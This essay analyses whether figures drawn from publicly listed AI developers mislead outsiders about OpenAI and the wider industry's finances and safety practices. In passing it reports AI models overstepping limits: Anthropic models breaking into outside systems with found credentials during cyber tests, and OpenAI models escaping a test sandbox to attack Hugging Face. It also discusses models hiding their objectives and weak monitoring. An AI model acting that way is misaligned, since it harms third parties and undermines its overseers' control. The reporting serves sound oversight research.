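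In the November amendment, Anthropic put its own total at $895.4 billion, covering purchase commitments and leases of every kind, including agreements signed after September 30. Nearly all of it was for compute and infrastructure. The total's definition, its date and the contracts it included had therefore all changed since September, though to different degrees.

Growth in the contracts that appear in both lists explains about 6% of the $377 billion rise. Google's rose by $10.2 billion to $121.3 billion. Microsoft's rose by $13.5 billion to $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Amazon's stayed at $110 billion. The cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, which were not among the six partners, account for up to another $86 billion. Nolan reported that much of the amended total relates to the Anthropic Direct data centers. Most of the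 rise came from agreements outside the September list, but the published totals don't show how many of them were new and how many the earlier count had left out.

The early part of the rise looks smaller when only firm obligations are counted. According to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, Anthropic could not avoid paying about 80% of the $518 billion, or roughly $414 billion. Tully put the non-cancellable part of the $630 billion at 70%, or $441 billion. Between those two counts, the headline total rose by 22% but the firm part by only 7%.

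AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reported that Anthropic could terminate $213.8 billion of the amended $895.4 billion total, or that this part depended on conditions. Excluding it leaves about $682 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) noted a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside the total. An outsider could defend any figure from $682 billion to $1.07 trillion, depending on what the estimate was meant to include.

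The $69.8 billion that Anthropic expected to pay in the 12 months after September 30 is a better guide to near-term compute use than any of these. It is about three times Anthropic's annualized second-quarter compute cost. Nearly half of the $895.4 billion falls due before the end of 2030, and the rest is spread over later years, when Anthropic's plans could change a great deal.

### Why xAI is hard to score

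SpaceX never published separate accounts for xAI, and its AI segment also includes the social network X. Suppose an outsider had correctly estimated xAI's annual loss at $5 billion and X had lost $1 billion. The segment would show a loss of $6 billion, and the correct estimate would look 17% too low. If X had made a $1 billion profit, the same estimate would look 25% too high. The segment's results are therefore not a fair test of earlier reports about xAI's spending.

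A prospectus can also change before the company sells any shares. SpaceX warned on the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026) that the information was "not complete and may be changed". Anthropic's amendment shows why outsiders should note which version they are using.

### Who controls Anthropic

Estimates of Anthropic's governance were less accurate than those of its revenue. Augment expected public shareholders to accept oversight by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial interest in the company who would eventually choose most of the board. In the usual technology listing, founders keep control through shares with extra votes. PitchBook (2026), a data provider, instead treated founder control and the trust's future status as open questions that the S-1 would settle.

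Anthropic turned out to have both arrangements, with one special class of shares for the founders (Class F) and another for the trust (Class T). In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if employees side with them, while the trust takes over once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Outsiders who had counted on the trust to restrain the founders would have to revise that view, and they could not have learned this from estimates of revenue or spending.

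### What Anthropic wrote about safety

Anthropic's prospectus devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 pages. Mills reported that Anthropic's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for those in Meta's prospectus.

Most of those words describe things that might happen. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with great autonomy. It also warned that models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted the less familiar risk that a misbehaving model could undermine the work meant to detect misbehaviour, because Anthropic's models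 increasingly carry out its safety research. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder to measure whether they share their developers' aims.

The statements about past events are much better evidence of conduct. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

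It also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Applied to first-half revenue alone, that would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. The percentage is hard to compare with any other developer's, because a company that looked less carefully for violations would find fewer and report a lower one.

The November amendment added a warning that Anthropic might "imminently" reach the threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for adding safeguards as models become more capable. An outsider who read only the October version would have missed this important safety warning, although Rijo saw the amendment mainly as an update of the accounts.

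Mills called Anthropic's prospectus "unusually candid", but Mowshowitz thought it played down the danger "quite a lot". In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated most problems with controlling its models as ordinary engineering, and understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would slow its frontier work only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that its core business plan was to have AI build better AI.

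The two judgments are compatible because Anthropic's warnings are extreme compared with those in other prospectuses but mild compared with what its leaders say elsewhere. Nolan noted that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, whereas a warning that AI "could" pose existential risks is consistent with almost any probability. Mowshowitz's complaint about the passive voice is also partly fair, since Anthropic wrote of systems that "were misused, replicated, weaponized" without naming anyone who might do these things or fail to prevent them.

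Liability explains some of this wording. A company selling shares to the public is liable to buyers for material misstatements and omissions in its registration statement, even if it did not intend to mislead them. The usual legal protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. Because omitting a warning could be very expensive and adding one costs almost nothing, lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. A risk's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence that managers worry about it.

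The same liability discourages companies from making definite promises. If Anthropic had pledged to delay any model that failed a certain test and then released one anyway, shareholders could have sued. The absence of such a pledge from the prospectus therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic would release a model that failed. Liability also makes some past incidents hard to leave out, because a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. This is a good reason to give more weight to the four models' break-ins than to the general warnings around them.

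Marketing also affects the text. Anthropic sells its models partly on its reputation for caution, and its founders told prospective shareholders that it was "a deeply values-driven organization". Warnings about powerful AI support that reputation and also imply that the product is powerful. But investors might not want a company that would give up large profits for safety, which could explain why Mowshowitz found that the text understated Anthropic's willingness to do so. Anthropic also listed its reputation among the risks, because employees might leave if they stopped believing in its commitment to safety.

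### Why the results may not carry over to OpenAI

Since xAI can't be scored, the two listings test earlier estimates for only one developer, Anthropic, and OpenAI's finances look very different. Augment cited a report that OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of around −122%, which implies an operating loss of $7.0 billion. Anthropic's margin in the same quarter was −35%. Applying that margin to OpenAI's revenue would have predicted a loss of only $2.0 billion. Augment warned that the companies may use different definitions, but these would have to differ enormously to account for a $5 billion gap.

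Leaks about OpenAI's finances may not be as accurate either. When Anthropic showed investors its first-quarter revenue, it was about to submit accounts to the SEC and had good reason to use numbers it could defend. OpenAI has some of the same incentive because it has also submitted a draft, but it may not have to publish anything until 2027.

Selection also affects which estimates can be checked. Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit was 74% higher than the leaked projection. A company that had fallen short by as much might have postponed its offering, leaving outsiders no prospectus to check the projection against. Profit estimates may therefore tend to look too low among developers that list. If good results were part of the reason Anthropic went ahead, it would be a mistake to raise an estimate of OpenAI's profits because Anthropic's were higher than expected.

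Anthropic's candour about safety is an equally uncertain guide to what OpenAI would disclose. OpenAI would face the same liability in a prospectus, but it has a different reputation to protect and different incidents to explain. It might also report a lower figure for policy violations than Anthropic's 5% to 7% because it defined them more narrowly or looked for them less thoroughly, even if its customers behaved no better.

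## Whether the bias is large enough to mislead monitoring of safety conduct

An outsider who predicts OpenAI's conduct from that of Anthropic or Alphabet will make some error. That error misleads a regulator, investor or researcher only if it is large enough to change what they do.

The size of the bias has to be compared with the distance between the true score and the threshold for action. Suppose a regulator will inspect an industry if its average safety score falls below 50. If the true average is 60, an estimate of 80 doesn't change the regulator's decision. An estimate of 52 when the true average is 48 is a much smaller error, but it would lead the regulator not to inspect.

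### Compute and finances

For total compute, the bias is unlikely to mislead anyone who knows about it. Listed companies' laboratories, counting xAI and Anthropic, used about 72% of the compute of the five large American developers at the end of 2025. A researcher who took that share for the total would underestimate it by 28%. World AI compute has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, so this error is equivalent to using a figure four months out of date. An error of that size is unlikely to change the compute threshold a legislature chooses for a law meant to last several years.

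The trend is more likely to mislead. Reclassifying xAI and Anthropic as listed companies raises the listed total from 2.6 million to 4.4 million H100-equivalents, and a researcher might mistake that jump for a sudden acceleration. But the listing dates are public, so the jump is easy to remove, and Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute separately.

Whether the bias in an estimate of a developer's finances is large enough to mislead depends on what the estimate is used for. Anthropic's operating margin predicted a quarterly loss of $2.0 billion for OpenAI, while leaked figures implied $7.0 billion. If losses equaled cash spent and neither grew, the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March would last 15 years at the predicted rate and a little over four at the leaked rate. The prediction would badly mislead an investor valuing OpenAI's shares. But a regulator who only wanted to know whether OpenAI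 might run out of money within a year, and perhaps cut its safety work, would reach the same conclusion from either figure.

### Safety scores by listing status

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers' safety practices on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its panel of seven experts considered 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before release, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic scored highest (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32), Zhipu (0.88), Alibaba (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33).

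Google, Meta, Zhipu and Alibaba were already listed on June 3. Only the groups change in the table. Each company's score stays the same, so the mean for all nine is always 1.27.

| Listing status as of | Listed mean | Private mean | Gap | Bias of the listed mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 3, 2026 | 1.27 | 1.28 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| After SpaceX listed in June | 1.15 | 1.44 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
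| After Anthropic listed in November | 1.40 | 1.03 | +0.37 | +0.12 |

The groups began with almost identical means. The listed mean then fell when xAI joined the listed group and rose when Anthropic did. A regulator who relied on the listed mean and intervened below 1.3 (a D+) would have acted in June but not in November. Failing to act in November would have been a mistake, because the mean for all nine was still below 1.3. At a threshold of 1.0 or 2.0, the bias would not have changed the regulator's decision.

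Nine developers are far too few to show that listing affects safety practice, or even predicts it. There are 84 ways to choose three private developers from the nine, and 45 of them give a gap of at least 0.37 points in either direction. The gap would have to be about 1.1 points, more than a full letter grade, for fewer than one in twenty choices to give one as large. The scores for Anthropic and xAI also predate their listing, so these figures can't show whether going public changes safety conduct, as it seems to have changed innovation in Bernstein's sample.

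Nationality also confounds the comparison. On June 3, the three private American developers averaged 1.86 and the two listed ones 1.67. In China, the two listed developers averaged 0.88, while DeepSeek, which is private, scored 0.47. In the table, the listed mean is above the overall mean, but weighting the five American developers by compute puts the listed mean after both listings at 1.83, below the overall mean of 1.96 for the five.

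Judging by the letter grades for the information-sharing part of the index, listed developers averaged 1.5 on June 3, slightly below the 1.7 average for private developers. Securities law requires little disclosure of what the index covers, such as the standing instructions companies give their models and their reporting of serious incidents.

Developers' scores differ much more by whether they completed the Future of Life Institute's survey than by whether they are publicly listed. The five that completed it (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu) averaged 1.83, and the four that didn't averaged 0.58. Some of this difference is automatic, because taking part counts as an indicator and the answers give graders more evidence. The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

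*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) has a narrower subject, namely how much 13 companies disclose about their main models. The average was only 40 out of 100, down significantly from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Some companies supplied a report on their own model, while the researchers had to compile one for the rest. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists which did which:

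| | Listed companies that supplied a report | Private companies that supplied a report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status in December 2025 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| With Anthropic and xAI counted as listed | 4 of 7 (57%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

The original difference looks large, but the listed companies would do at least this well about 18% of the time if listing were unrelated to performance. The difference almost disappears once Anthropic and xAI change groups, because neither supplied a report. Stanford HAI's longer article, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored just 14.

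### Pollution by listed and private firms

Economists have better evidence on pollution, because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires large emitters, listed or private, to report their emissions. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) matches EPA records for 2007 to 2016 to the accounts of 2,345 firms. It compares listed firms with independent private firms and with private firms controlled by private equity funds.

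Before adjustment, independent private firms emitted less greenhouse gas in total than listed firms, but more than twice as much per dollar of revenue. Shive and Forster then compared firms in the same industry, state and year, and adjusted for size, debt and reliance on physical capital. After these adjustments, independent private firms emitted less per dollar of revenue than listed firms, and their total emissions were 33% lower in the EPA's broad reporting program and 72% lower among the heaviest emitters. The 33% figure is statistically weak (p = 0.08). Firms under private equity control did not differ clearly from listed ones.

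Independent private firms also faced fewer EPA enforcement actions, though this result weakened when the economists matched each private firm to a similar listed one. A Heckman-style correction for firms' decisions to list did not change the findings. Among electric utilities, whose output the economists could measure directly, independent private firms emitted nearly a fifth less than listed ones. About half of that difference disappeared when the economists controlled for generator age, so some of it probably came from newer equipment.

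The direction of the result doesn't carry over to AI. Many of the private energy firms were customer-owned cooperatives, whereas OpenAI's investors expect a profit. OpenAI may have more in common with the firms under private equity control, which polluted about as much as listed ones. Theory doesn't settle the direction either. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* predicts that firms with many small shareholders will pollute less, because a small shareholder gives up little profit but gets the same cleaner air.

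Shive and Forster found that listed and private firms in the same industry can differ by a third or more in conduct that harms outsiders, which would be enough to change many decisions. They could discover this only because the EPA collects comparable measurements from both groups, many of them from hourly monitors on smokestacks. Nobody collects such measurements of how carefully AI developers test their models.

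Shive and Forster found that each extra mention of "greenhouse gas" in a firm's 10-K was associated with about 2% higher emissions. They think that firms with large emissions were rightly reporting a risk to their business. Among private firms, those that had to file a 10-K emitted more than those that did not, although the filers were concentrated among the largest energy producers. By analogy, a long discussion of AI catastrophes in a developer's risk factors may indicate that its models are dangerous without indicating that the developer is careful.

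### The weakest developer and the average

Average conduct is a poor target for monitoring if a single AI developer could cause a catastrophe, because careful testing at Anthropic doesn't make a dangerous model at another company any safer. An average is sensible for greenhouse gases, since every ton enters the same atmosphere and a clean firm can offset a dirty one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer scoring 0 has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and that each extra point cuts the chance tenfold. Five developers scoring 2.0 each would have a combined chance of about 0.5%. If four scored 2.5 and the fifth scored 0, the average would still be 2.0, but the combined chance would be about 10%.

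If the fifth developer is the private one, an outsider sees a mean of 2.5 for the listed developers, which is biased by only half a point. But an outsider who assumed that the fifth developer resembled the others would estimate the combined chance at about 0.16%, which is more than 60 times too low.

This error has a known direction, unlike the bias in the average. The lowest score in the industry can't be higher than the lowest score among listed developers, so listed data can only overstate the industry's minimum. In the Future of Life Institute's scores, the lowest listed developer was Alibaba with 0.87 on June 3, and has been xAI with 0.65 since SpaceX listed. The industry's minimum in both cases was Mistral's 0.33.

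The developer with the lowest score isn't necessarily the most dangerous, because a fairly careful company with the most capable model could do more harm than a careless one with a mediocre model. Someone monitoring the risk of catastrophe would therefore pay particular attention to OpenAI, which scored well but used the most compute of the five large American developers.

### What filings could have shown about OpenAI's July incident

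In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20 and announced this the next day. Both companies were private, so neither had to file anything with the SEC.

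A listed OpenAI would have had to file an 8-K if it decided that the incident was material. It might have decided otherwise, since it found no effect on customer data or on how its products worked. The damage to its reputation, however, would have been an argument for filing. An 8-K would have had to describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company, but not why the models behaved as they did, which is what a safety researcher would most want to know.

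Outsiders learned much more from METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities and behaviour in AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, which they could do only with OpenAI's permission. They found that the incident was much larger than people had believed, as Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported.

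Anthropic's four break-ins, which its prospectus described in October, had also been disclosed while the company was still private. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), dated September 9, explains that the company disclosed three of them on July 30. Its first search missed the fourth, which it found in August while gathering records to share with METR. Without METR's request, Anthropic might not have known about that one. An outsider who waited for the prospectus would have learned of the incidents between seven weeks and three months late.

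Relying on filings clearly fails the decision test for incidents. A regulator considering stricter rules for containing models during tests would have found nothing about the July incident in any filing by OpenAI. Listing would have only partly solved this, because disclosure would still have depended largely on what OpenAI considered material.

### Is the bias serious or tolerable?

People who consider the bias serious can point out that the one large American developer without public accounts also uses the most compute. They can also argue that safety practices change too fast for old evidence to replace the missing disclosures. Between the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, about half a year apart, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. A private developer's conduct could deteriorate just as quickly while its listed rivals' filings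 still looked reassuring.

The best reply is that the bias misleads few people, because hardly anyone monitors OpenAI's safety conduct through other companies' filings. The institute graded OpenAI directly, METR has investigated it on site, and OpenAI publishes reports on its models. This reply is convincing as long as OpenAI continues to cooperate, but companies can stop cooperating. xAI answered the institute's earlier surveys but not the latest one.

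Others may find the bias tolerable because listed and private developers behave similarly. Their average scores were nearly equal in June. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Two of the four were listed at the time and two were private. The same four took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk of AI agents inside the companies acting against their developers' wishes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. If competition shapes conduct more than ownership does, the listed developers may be a fair guide to the private ones.

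However, similar group averages don't make individual developers predictable. In June, private developers had both the lowest and highest scores of all nine developers, 0.33 and 2.66, so the listed companies' mean of 1.27 was almost useless for predicting any one private developer's score. The similarities that outsiders have noticed also come mostly from companies that agreed to an assessment or published something about themselves.

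The bias seems tolerable when estimating a rough average of safety practice, but not when judging OpenAI or the weakest developer. The evidence also suggests that, for safety conduct, whether a company is publicly listed matters less than what it chooses to disclose. A useful source would have to be independent of both a company's listing status and its disclosure choices.

### Sources that do not depend on listing

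The California law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to both listed and private developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

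The state receives incident reports and internal-use summaries in confidence, and developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish. Developers must say how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

Most types of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. One type covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether OpenAI's July incident would qualify. The revenue threshold also creates a selection problem, because a well-funded developer with little revenue escapes the heavier duties.

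The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Developers that sign this chapter agree to assess severe risks, in most cases with help from independent evaluators, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's underlying duties bind any company that puts such a model on the European market.

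Whether a developer signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice doesn't track whether it was publicly listed. Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral while they were private, but Meta refused. A signature is also weak evidence of careful conduct, since Mistral signed and finished last in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. The detailed reports go to the AI Office, so the regulator may learn a lot that outside researchers don't see. It is less clear how far the duties apply to models kept for internal research, and OpenAI attributed its July incident mainly to such a model.

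METR's outside reviews of Anthropic are much more detailed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that the claim was correct as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

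The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders relying on published material would therefore have been too optimistic, even though Anthropic had the institute's highest grade for sharing information. This is a direct measurement of the error that voluntary disclosure can cause, though only in one case.

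Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR's reviewers had far more access for a second assessment in November, but they could publish less of what they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers have to take more on trust.

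In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In its amended prospectus that week, Anthropic described a similar threshold as one it had not yet reached. The two thresholds may not be identical, but an investor who read only the prospectus would have thought the problem lay entirely in the future.

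Six companies signed voluntary commitments, known as the White House accord, on September 29, 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It includes all five large American developers but not Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese or European company, so four of the five lowest scorers in the Future of Life Institute's index are outside it.

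The companies have since agreed that by December 31 each will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Stan notes that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies hire the auditors themselves, as they do for their financial accounts, but financial auditors follow detailed common standards and publish an opinion. Safety audits would let outsiders compare OpenAI with its listed rivals only if the auditors asked similar questions and published enough of the answers. The companies have until January 31, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, to put minimum internal standards in place, so the first auditors may start work before those standards exist.
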